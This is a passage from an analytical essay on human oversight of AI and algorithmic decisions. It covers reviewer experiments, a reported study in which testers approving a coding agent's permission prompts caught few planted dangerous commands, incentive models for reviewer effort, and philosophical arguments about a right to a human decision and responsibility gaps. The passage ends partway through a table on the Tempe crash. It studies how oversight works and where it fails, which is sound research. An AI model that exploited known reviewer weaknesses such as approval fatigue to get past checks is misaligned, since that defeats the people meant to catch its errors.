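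The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the generic AI, which gave discriminatory advice. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. Yet they didn't follow either AI very much. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, and the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it.

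Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the result to algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is good, rather than to automation bias. The advice had only a weak influence, though it was enough to reverse a slight preference. A reviewer who constantly overrides the AI can still be useless as a safeguard if her overrides are unrelated to its faults. In the follow-up interviews, participants said they could judge an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities better than an AI could. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override it, and put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

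An important limitation of the experiment is that it paid participants for performance, and the generic models were also more accurate (about 91%, against 85% for the fair ones), so someone who followed the discriminatory advice was doing what the researchers paid her to do. A reviewer whose employer rewarded her for stopping discrimination might behave differently. In Chan's lending experiment, people who could see that the AI penalised women and non-white borrowers overrode it more. But in a University of Washington hiring experiment that used simulated advice with different amounts of racial bias, people's choices mirrored the AI's, according to the trade magazine HRD (*Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*).

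Discrimination is also hard to catch one case at a time. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody can judge whether an output is biased without some idea of what the unbiased outcome would have been. A recruiter who sees a man ranked above a woman can't tell from that pair whether the ranking is unfair, but an auditor who compares a thousand rankings might. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the experiment, therefore recommends a shift from individual reviewers to a wider system that monitors outcomes.

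### Approving one prompt after another

Reviewers of software agents face a different difficulty, because they have to approve many small actions, nearly all of them harmless. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands.

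Anthropic published these figures in the announcement of the product that replaces the prompts, so it had an interest in making human review look bad. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between groups of people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest to click. Still, even 17% is very low for commands the researchers had chosen to be obviously dangerous.

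According to the announcement, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before it starts work. A rejection doesn't necessarily mean the user caught an error, because she may just have wanted something else, but people evidently do exercise judgement over some requests. Plans come up less often than commands, and they concern the user's goals, about which she already has an opinion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for when an agent keeps asking and its user stops paying attention.

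### Why rarer errors cost more to catch

The economists Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon at the Wharton business school argue that paying reviewers to be careful gets more expensive as the AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, summarises their argument without the mathematics.

Suppose that checking a case properly takes effort the reviewer values at $1, and gives her an 80% chance of catching an error if there is one. Her employer can't see whether she has checked, so it pays her a bonus for every correct decision. Checking earns her extra money only when the AI is wrong and she catches the error. On average, a check therefore earns her the AI's error rate × 0.8 × the bonus, and she will check only if that exceeds $1.

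| AI's error rate | Bonus needed per correct decision |
|---|---|
| 20% | $6.25 |
| 5% | $25 |
| 1% | $125 |

The reviewer collects the bonus on almost every case whether she checks or not, because the AI is nearly always right. At an error rate of 1%, the employer has to pay roughly $125 a case to get $1 of effort. If a missed error costs $10,000, each check prevents $80 of expected losses. That is well worth $1 of effort, but the employer won't pay $125 for it. Bastani and Cachon suggest that such an organisation might rationally delay using the AI, accept its occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

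More elaborate bonuses don't solve the problem. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that if pay depends only on accuracy and can't fall below zero, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. But their model includes only money and effort. A clinician may also check because she cares about the patient or fears a lawsuit. Professional conscience probably reduces the pay needed to keep her checking, but it has to last through thousands of cases in which checking turns out to have been unnecessary.

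Yin, Su and Li propose getting round this by planting errors, as in the tests described in the previous section, and paying a bonus for catching them. In the example, if one case in 20 is a planted error and the reviewer earns slightly over $25 for each one she catches, checking is worth just over $1 per case to her. This costs the employer just over $1 per case on average, however rare the AI's real errors are. The scheme depends on her being unable to tell planted errors from ordinary cases.

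### Losing the skill

A reviewer who wants to check the AI's work also needs to have kept the skill to do it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which an operator gets less practice as the machine does more, and so is less prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this applies to AI agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI instead of drafting them. She may eventually get worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

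The loss would make the reviewer less likely to be right when she disagrees with the AI. If her accuracy in the first example falls from 80% to 70% while the AI's stays at 90%, and their errors remain independent, she is right in only 7 of every 34 disagreements. To improve on the AI's accuracy, she would have to keep her answer almost four times as often when she is right as when she is wrong, up from 2.25 times.

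It is much less clear how fast this happens to people who review AI for a living. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on fading skills and vigilance, but some of it studied tasks very different from reviewing. For example, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which doesn't show that a radiologist will miss more tumours. In the heart-sounds study, experienced participants handled the AI's failure no better than the others, so lack of skill may not be reviewers' main problem. In any case, the usual remedy takes little effort. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the system, just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. An organisation that gives reviewers some cases without the AI's answer, to measure how well they do alone, already provides this practice.

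### Green's critique of oversight policies

Governments have made human review a standard condition for using algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on the subject. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

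Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies expect of them. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp the output. When officials have discretion to override the algorithm, they often make the decision worse. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial and detained them instead. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted facial recognition too much, judging its matches correct at three times the real rate.

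Policies that ask for meaningful input usually require that the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and considers all the relevant information. Green objects that judges could already disagree, that explanations have not improved oversight and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, and that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify. These problems stem from a mismatch Bainbridge had noticed, in which an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions.

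The second charge is that oversight policies do harm by making bad algorithms acceptable. Officials and the public feel safe because a human has the last word, so they ask fewer questions about the software, and front-line staff get the blame when it fails. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of being arrested again. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because there is no reason to use the score if it is not allowed to change a sentence, and the court's doubts remain if it is. An agency that would trust an algorithm only with frequent overrides should improve it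 or stop using it.

Green does not conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide alone. He wants "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify an algorithm before it can use one. The agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable however well the algorithm works, as he believes police facial recognition is. If not, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs:

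| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Humans decide, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | Humans decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or alone | Humans decide, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people would work with the algorithm, the agency would have to show by experiment that they can oversee it and that decisions improve. It would test lay people first, then the officials who will use the system, and keep monitoring them afterwards. The agency would then have to publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the city council has discussed it in public and approved it. Until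 an agency has made its case, Green assumes that oversight doesn't work.

### A reply to Green

Defenders of human review can accept most of this evidence and still think Green's first charge is too sweeping. People and AI together did better than either alone where people were better than the AI. Green himself mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate see a score that predicts whether a child will be removed from home. An evaluation found that they were able to override many of the tool's errors. Green also says it is an open question how much oversight could improve with better design, and calls cognitive forcing promising, although later results for it have been mixed.

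Some of the overrides that Green counts as harmful are also hard to evaluate. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime if released, so a judge who detained more people than the algorithm recommended may have made more mistakes or may have been more cautious. Treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score is much harder to defend.

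An unreliable safeguard may still be worth having. A person who stops 14 of every 100 dangerous commands prevents 14 accidents, which is a net benefit if she doesn't block too many safe commands and nobody takes less care elsewhere because she is there. Green thinks governments fail to meet the second condition. Knowing the catch rate matters for the same reason, since a company that believes its reviewers catch nearly everything is likely to take less care elsewhere than one that knows they catch one in seven.

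The defender's best objection is that Green puts the burden of proof only on the new process. He would have officials keep deciding without the algorithm until an agency has shown that people and the algorithm work well together, but nobody has to show that officials decide well on their own. He accepts there is evidence that algorithms predict more accurately and fairly than public servants. Both meta-analyses found that people did better on average with AI than without it. Where unaided officials make many mistakes, delay harms the people affected by them. Green answers, correctly, that an agency can make other reforms while it waits, but a fair comparison would hold the existing process to the same standard as the new one. However, this objection supports giving officials the software and doesn't show that they are good at checking it.

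Experiments also can't test reviewers on a failure that nobody has thought of, and handling the unforeseen is one of the main reasons for having a human. An agency that dropped its reviewers because they missed the errors in a trial might regret it when the software broke in a new way. But this argument is weaker if people don't reliably notice when software breaks, and in the heart-sounds study most didn't, even when every recommendation was wrong.

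The defender does better to agree to the test. The Parliament Magazine article argues that human oversight can work, but in the experiment it reports, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article calls for the EU's AI Act to require tests of oversight. For Medicare, this could mean that contractors publish the share of planted errors that their clinicians catch. A high share would give patients some reason to trust the clinician's signature. If the share were low, the signature could no longer reassure anyone, which would answer much of Green's second charge.

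Green thinks some uses of algorithms are unjust however accurate they are, and that a reviewer who caught every error would only make those uses harder to oppose. Facial recognition that never picked out the wrong person would still let the police follow people around a city. The officer who checks each match can confirm that it is the right person, but legislators have to decide whether the police should be tracking people.

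## The view that people are owed a human decision

Some philosophers and lawyers think that people in authority can owe someone a human decision even when it would be no more accurate than a decision made by software. Even if Medicare's software never wrongly refused a treatment, a patient it turned down could still complain that nobody had considered her. US law already protects some procedures for reasons other than accuracy. For example, a criminal defendant may represent herself even if she would do no better than with a lawyer. The arguments for a human decision differ in what they require the human to do, and signing the software's recommendation satisfies few of them.

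### Respect for the person

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), starts from "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of the respect that people deserve simply because they are moral agents. Susienka argues that someone who faces prison, or the refusal of a life-saving treatment, deserves to have another person see her as an individual and a moral equal. Software that judges her by her postcode, or by what usually happens to similar patients, doesn't do this. Susienka thinks that even if the software treated everybody the same, it would fail to give any of them this respect.

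To show this respect, the Medicare clinician would have to look at the patient's circumstances, understand what a refusal would mean for the patient, and be willing to let that affect the decision. If the clinician reads only the recommendation and signs it, the patient has received only the software's assessment.

Susienka also argues that probability reveals nothing about an individual case, which is too strong. A doctor who knows that nine in ten similar patients recover knows something about this patient's prospects, and human experts often rely on such knowledge. Software can take account of personal details too. The argument is more convincing as a claim about recognition. Susienka thinks an AI can't recognise anyone as an equal, however much it knows about them, because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability.

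### Being heard and given reasons

The legal theorist Lon Fuller thought that a court's judgement differs from other decisions in that the affected person takes part by presenting evidence and arguments. Jeremy Waldron, another legal theorist, thinks such procedures treat people as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) discusses both ideas as reasons to doubt that a machine could be a judge.

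A hearing can also bring out facts. Officials refused federal housing assistance to Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, because an automated background check was wrong. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. But on Fuller's and Waldron's view, Taylor would have had a claim to a hearing even if she had no new facts to offer.

A hearing is worth something only if someone listens before the decision is final, understands the objection, answers it, and can change the result. Giving reasons requires only insight into how the decision was made. Neither task obviously requires a human. Software can take a statement and reply to it, so anyone who wants a person to do the listening also has to argue that only a person can understand what someone says about her own life.

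### A decider who could be in the same position

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that people who judge others should themselves be liable to judgement. Their main example is the criminal jury, where a juror can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of God go I". They say the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants. A verdict from jurors who could themselves be tried is a form of self-rule, because the community is applying to one of its members a law that binds them all.

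*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that if people are owed a human decision, that would be a reason to keep human judgement in some areas even if machines became better by every practical measure. It also connects this view with mercy, which it describes as essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle.

The human therefore has to be someone the same rule could affect, and needs enough discretion to let that possibility influence the decision. The Medicare clinician meets the first condition, since she will probably be a Medicare patient one day, but she fails the second if her employer expects her to apply a checklist. Many human officials would fail the first condition, so the argument, if applied consistently, would exclude them as well as machines. A citizen who decides deportation cases will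 almost certainly never face deportation, and a rich judge is unlikely ever to need housing assistance.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. For instance, if we want judges to be vulnerable so that they won't impose punishments they couldn't bear themselves, strict limits on punishment might restrain an AI just as well. This answers the argument only if role reversal has no value of its own. Someone who thinks that citizens should govern one another would still object to a lenient AI judge.

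### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka's main claim is that when a decision could change someone's life, a human has to "bear the moral weight" of it. That person must judge that it is the right thing to do to her, knowing how it will affect her life, and then tell her. This requirement applies even when the decision is correct, so it differs from having someone to blame for mistakes. Susienka thinks the requirement is strongest where the decider already has duties to the affected person, as a doctor has to a patient or a judge to a defendant.

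A judge who merely reports the software's conclusion hasn't endorsed it. Susienka doubts that a power to override solves the problem, because reviewers face pressure not to use it and the arrangement puts distance between them and the people affected. The Medicare clinician would have to conclude for herself that the treatment should not go ahead, and be prepared to defend that conclusion to the patient. She could presumably consult the software first, but she could hardly reach her own conclusion properly on 40 files a day.

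Susienka argues that the decider loses something too. A judge who approves sentences set by software may stop asking whether the law should require such long ones, a question she would keep facing if she had to impose them herself. Following the philosopher John Dewey, Susienka thinks democracy suffers when people stop feeling responsible for how their society works. Susienka offers no data to support this prediction about how people will behave.

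The patient can't see whether anyone felt the weight of deciding her case. If two clinicians study their files equally carefully and write equally frank letters of refusal, but only one loses sleep over it, it would be odd to say that the other wronged her patient. So the requirement is more plausible as a rule about what clinicians do than about what they feel. Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered biased treatment might reasonably prefer it, but still claims that something is lost in those cases and that the public should decide when the loss is too great.

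### Huq's case against a general right

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq examined the main justifications for such a right and concluded that none of them supports a general one. Susienka mistakenly names him as an advocate of the right. Huq focused on decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those about welfare and bail, and on a right to have a human review them after the software has decided.

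Accuracy is the easiest justification to reject. US courts promise only a process with an acceptable rate of error, not a correct decision for everyone, and Huq thinks software often makes fewer errors than people.

He then considers whether taking part has value in itself. The right to represent oneself suggests that it does, but Huq points out that most defendants choose a lawyer instead. He argues that the law protects a wider right to choose who speaks for them. As for dignity, appearing before an official can be humiliating. A powerful stranger goes through your failings in public, perhaps in a hurry, and may dislike you. A welfare claimant might find software less degrading. Huq suspects that the wish for a human may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", which our children may not share. A hope for mercy can't support a right either, because nobody is entitled to mercy.

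These points refute the assumption that human contact is always respectful. They are weaker against Susienka's view, since a contemptuous official doesn't show recognition respect either. Huq concedes in a footnote that he can't fully answer the claim that a state earns its citizens' allegiance by letting them take part in its decisions, though he doesn't find the claim compelling.

Huq's strongest objection concerns Catherine Taylor's case, in which a human caught the error. A right to human review would also apply to people whom the software had judged correctly, and he expects the ability to appeal to depend on money and education as well as on having a good case. As evidence that discretion can do harm, he notes that after the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom over sentences in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities grew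 too.

Suppose software refuses 1,000 requests for treatment, and 100 of the refusals are wrong. Of those 100 patients, 40 appeal, and so do 180 of the other 900. A reviewer reverses 70% of the wrong refusals she sees and 20% of the correct ones, so she corrects 28 mistakes and makes 36 new ones. The right to appeal has added eight errors overall, but it has still made things better if refusing a necessary treatment is more than about 1.3 times as bad as paying for an unnecessary one. Huq is right that sympathy for the 28 can make us forget the 36, though for medical treatment the 28 probably matter more.

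The right to a human decision might instead rest on the state's duty to give reasons, but Huq observes that officials often give none. The Supreme Court, for example, usually turns cases away without explanation. Besides, the people who design the software do have reasons for the goals and data they choose. But those reasons explain the general rule, and Taylor wanted to know why it applied to her.

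Huq takes more seriously the idea that the state should judge people on evidence about them as individuals. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that it is blue now. A friend who looks at the screen has a better kind of evidence, because she would have noticed if it were another color. This difference matters when a court punishes someone for a past act. If courts convicted people on statistics about others like them, behaving well would not keep anyone out of prison, so the law would deter less. But Huq argues that governments mostly use machine learning to make predictions, for which statistics are legitimate, and that software can also use individual evidence.

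The remaining justifications concern society as a whole. Human decisions may slow the state down, limit its power over citizens, or leave room for the law to develop. Huq has some sympathy with these aims but thinks audits and other institutions would serve them better than a right that works only if scattered individuals use it. He tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead, made by software with sound training data that meets proper standards, including those on privacy and equality.

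However, Huq makes an exception for decisions with an ethical component, because he thought machines would not be able to make them well in the foreseeable future. This leaves humans a great deal to decide, including how severely someone deserves to be punished. But the exception looks less secure than it did in 2020, because language models can now discuss moral questions at length. If machines become good at ethical decisions, anyone who still wants a human to make them will need the moral arguments that Huq rejects.

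### Adams-Prassl's alternative

The Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl judges the right to a human decision in European data protection law more harshly. *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) considers the reasons people have given for the right, from accuracy to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". Adams-Prassl had already argued in *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025) that a single rule can't suit areas as different as consumer finance, healthcare and employment, and that human intervention sometimes makes matters worse.

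He would involve people at other points. Those affected by a system could help to shape it beforehand ("before the loop"), challenge individual decisions afterwards ("after the loop"), and benefit from regular reviews of its overall effects ("above the loop"). This would partly address the moral arguments, because a patient who appeals to a human can be heard and get an answer. But if she doesn't appeal, there may never be a person who considers her case or takes responsibility for refusing her.

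Adams-Prassl would also allow bans on automating particular decisions, such as dismissing an employee. So his objection is to a general right, and someone who thinks we owe a human decision only to people facing prison or dismissal could accept most of it. Goldenfein (2026), in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, complains that writers on the value of human agency don't connect it to real examples of automation, a criticism that applies more directly to the philosophers. A judge who makes the final decision may be able to do everything Susienka wants, but a worker who checks outputs for a contractor may not have the time or authority.

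### Whether people see human decisions as fairer

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested how Americans judge the fairness of human and AI judges. In their first experiment, 1,710 people each read one of three stories in which a man named John Smith was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a marijuana charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether people could understand how the decision-maker had weighed the facts. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. Participants rated how far they agreed that the procedure was fair, from 1 to 7. A second experiment used only the bail story, with 5,086 people.

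| Effect on fairness rating | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Understandable decision instead of not | +0.31 | +0.30 |

People thought the human procedure slightly fairer than the algorithmic one. The gap did not differ significantly between the stories, although the researchers had thought people might mind an algorithm less for a camera refund than for a prison sentence. A hearing before the algorithm, in which John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, raised ratings about as much as a hearing before a human. In the second experiment, the gains from a hearing and an understandable decision add up to about the size of the gap. An algorithm with both should therefore seem about as fair as a human with neither, though a human with both would still seem fairer.

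The researchers also asked participants what they thought of the decision-maker. In an exploratory analysis, the gap had more to do with doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness than with doubts about whether it understood John or let him speak. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, in *Fair governance with humans and machines*, likewise found that beliefs about accuracy partly explained fairness ratings in policing, school admissions and refugee placement. These findings weaken the use of such ratings as evidence that people want a human regardless of accuracy. People who want a human because they expect fewer mistakes may change their minds if the software proves more accurate.

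*Ruled by robots* (2024) reports an online experiment on redistributive decisions that affected the participants themselves, whereas the people who rated the fictional John Smith's treatment had no stake in it. Over 60% preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision-maker, yet participants regarded the decisions more favourably when humans had made them. Their ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and their ideas of fairness. People's choice of decision-maker beforehand may therefore be a poor guide to how they will feel about the decision afterwards, and vice versa.

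### Feeling fairly treated

In the latest experiments, people responded to the mere presence of a human. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants to evaluate decisions by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Human review closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people viewed joint human–AI decisions much like human ones.

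A judge who glances at an algorithm's recommendation and approves it has not listened to the defendant, considered his circumstances or formed her own view of the sentence. Yet most onlookers thought this about as fair as a judge deciding the case without the algorithm. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. An agency that measured fairness by public opinion would have no reason to pay for a longer review.

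Feelings matter to some extent. Humiliating someone harms her even if the decision is right. The psychologist Tom Tyler's research also links being heard by officials with obeying the law later, although Huq notes that other researchers have challenged this evidence. But feeling fairly treated because of a false belief is a poor substitute for being treated fairly. One test is whether the patient would still think the process fair if she knew how long the clinician spent on her file and what the clinician read. A careful clinician could tell her, but a contractor that relied on token review would have good reason to hide it.

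### When reasons help the affected person

An explanation can placate a patient as well as persuade a reviewer. In the 2022 experiments by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, participants in the "understandable" condition gave higher ratings after reading only that the reasoning followed a flowchart that John or anyone else could work through. They never saw how the decision-maker had weighed his case. Henning and Langenbach also report, in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. Neither result shows that the affected person could have used the reasons to correct a mistake.

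A reason is useful to her only if it is specific enough to dispute, such as "no record of physical therapy" rather than "not medically necessary." It also has to be the real reason, since disproving a false one may change nothing, and it has to reach her while someone with the power to reverse the decision will still listen. A polite, fluent letter that meets none of these conditions may mainly persuade her that appealing is pointless.

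The number of complaints and appeals could drop in either case, so it is a bad measure of whether an explanation helped. The table continues the example of the 1,000 refusals, again with invented numbers.

| | No explanation | Soothing explanation | Specific explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals from the 100 wrongly refused | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Appeals from the 900 rightly refused | 180 | 90 | 90 |
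| Wrong refusals reversed | 28 | 14 | 42 |
| Right refusals reversed | 36 | 18 | 18 |

Both explanations reduce appeals, the soothing one from 220 to 110 and the specific one to 150. The soothing one discourages everyone equally, so half as many patients get back the treatment they need. The specific one persuades some people that the refusal was right and shows others how to prove it was wrong. It also partly meets Huq's objection, because a larger share of the people who appeal have a good case.

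To tell the two apart, Medicare could ask independent doctors to re-examine a random sample of refusals, including ones that nobody had appealed. If an explanation served patients, the patients whom the doctors judged wrongly refused would appeal at least as often as before, while the others would appeal less.

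## The view that the human is there to answer for the outcome

If Medicare wrongly refuses a patient treatment and the delay leaves her unable to walk, she may want compensation, an apology, and a penalty for anyone who was careless, as well as a reversal. Software can't give her the first three. It owns nothing, so it can't pay her. It can print the words "we are sorry", but an apology means little unless it comes from someone who understands what they did and could have done otherwise. Punishment has to take away something the offender cares about, such as their freedom or career.

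On this view, a human belongs in the loop so that someone can answer to the patient for the outcome, even if the software would make fewer mistakes alone. A clinician who knows she may have to defend a decision also has a reason to read the file before she signs off on it.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people usually assign responsibility for machines and other devices. If a candle in normal use sets fire to a house, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. By giving instructions, written or implied, about what the candle will do, the manufacturer transfers control of it to the owner.

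This arrangement doesn't work for machines that keep learning after they are sold. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and his company loses a lot of money. The building's staff gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted the failure, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. If neither had enough control, it would be unjust to blame either, and there is nobody else to blame. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in the 2007 article *Killer Robots*. Sparrow thought that if such a weapon committed a war crime, it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the commanding officer, and it would make no sense to punish the weapon.

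Having a person approve each decision closes the responsibility gap only if that person has the control that fair blame requires. Matthias dismisses this solution in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer. Its developers intended it for places without a senior pathologist, and Matthias argues that nobody would need it if an expert could check every result. He dismisses the solution too quickly, since an expert might be able to check ten diagnoses in the time it takes to make one. But he also points out that nobody can supervise a machine that has information they lack or works too fast for them to follow. A person who approves such a machine's decisions doesn't have the control needed to be fairly blamed for them.

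The book chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that a gap isn't necessarily a problem. One of Matthias's own examples supports the second point. If a remote-controlled Mars rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm, and radio signals take 20 minutes to reach it, we blame nobody and society bears the cost. Wrongful refusals of medical care are harder to treat as bad luck, because a contractor that earns money from refusals has chosen to use software it knows will sometimes be wrong.

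### Whether a persuaded reviewer is to blame

According to Matthias, holding someone responsible is fair only if she had control and knowledge. She must have known the relevant facts, been able to decide freely, and had suitable alternatives.

Suppose the clinician signs a denial because of the software's explanation that there is no record of physical therapy, and the explanation is wrong. She had some control, since she could have refused to sign, but she didn't know that the patient qualified for the treatment. Ignorance normally excuses people unless they are to blame for it. If the therapy notes were in the file and she had time to look, she is to blame for not looking, however convincing the explanation was. If her employer gave her two minutes per file, most of the blame belongs to the employer. If the therapy clinic never sent its notes and the file contained no sign of them, she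 has done nothing wrong.

The medical students in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues are a harder case. Some of them had chosen the right drug, then changed their minds after reading a fluent argument for the wrong one. We usually praise people for taking reasons seriously, and these students had no other evidence to consult. It would be harsh to blame them unless someone had warned them that the AI's reasons could sound just as good when it was wrong. A persuasive explanation is a weaker excuse for a reviewer who has had that warning and has a way to check the AI's answer.

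An explanation also affects how her decision looks afterwards. The record will show that she saw the reasons and agreed with them, so she will seem to have made an informed decision. If she had seen only a recommendation, it would be more obvious that she was relying on the software. A plausible but wrong explanation can therefore make it seem fairer to blame her, even though it left her no better informed.

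### Deciding the purpose first

Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, shares Crootof and colleagues' complaint that people call for human control without saying what it is for. She argues that an institution must decide the purpose before it can choose where to put the human and what the human needs to know. Her five purposes largely overlap with the nine roles Crootof and colleagues list, but she adds democratic participation or consent.

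If the human is there for safety, evidence about what works should determine where the human is placed. If the human is there to protect the dignity of people whom a weapon might kill, most accounts require a human to be the last link before the killing. An institution that wants someone to be responsible has more freedom, and could even choose the person arbitrarily, so long as everyone knows who it is. It may not need a reviewer at all for legal responsibility, because the law could hold the system's owner liable without proof of fault (strict liability).

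The purpose also determines what kind of explanation the human needs. Davidovic thinks that for safety it can be enough to know the common ways a system fails. Someone who is meant to be responsible for the outcome needs enough explanation to form a justified belief. Otherwise she could never justifiably use the system, and on some accounts of responsibility her ignorance would excuse her whenever it went wrong. A rationale that sounds equally convincing whether the AI is right or wrong can't justify a belief by itself. The Medicare clinician would need the file, and probably the software's error rate for that kind of request.

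Davidovic's suggestion that an institution could choose the responsible person arbitrarily works better for legal than for moral responsibility. The patient would know whom to sue, but an employee chosen this way doesn't deserve blame just because everyone knows her name.

### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the moral and legal blame, even though she had only limited control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

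One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that supplied cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters, one of which clogged and set off the accident.

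Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded to a stall by pulling the nose up instead of lowering it. Elish accepts that the pilots should have been able to recover. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated planes, and the manufacturer already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

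Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. Investigators and the press blamed the software. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and because months of inquiry had already taken place before the accidents became public. The article is about public perceptions of blame. The few famous accidents it discusses show that a human in the loop can make it harder to see who else was at fault, but they can't show how often operators take more than their share of the blame.

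### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Uber's rules required her to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She could take over at any moment by braking, steering or accelerating.

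The table follows the report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

| Seconds before impact | The software | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down, and has been for about 0.4 seconds |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Changes the classification repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Is looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around her | Is looking down |
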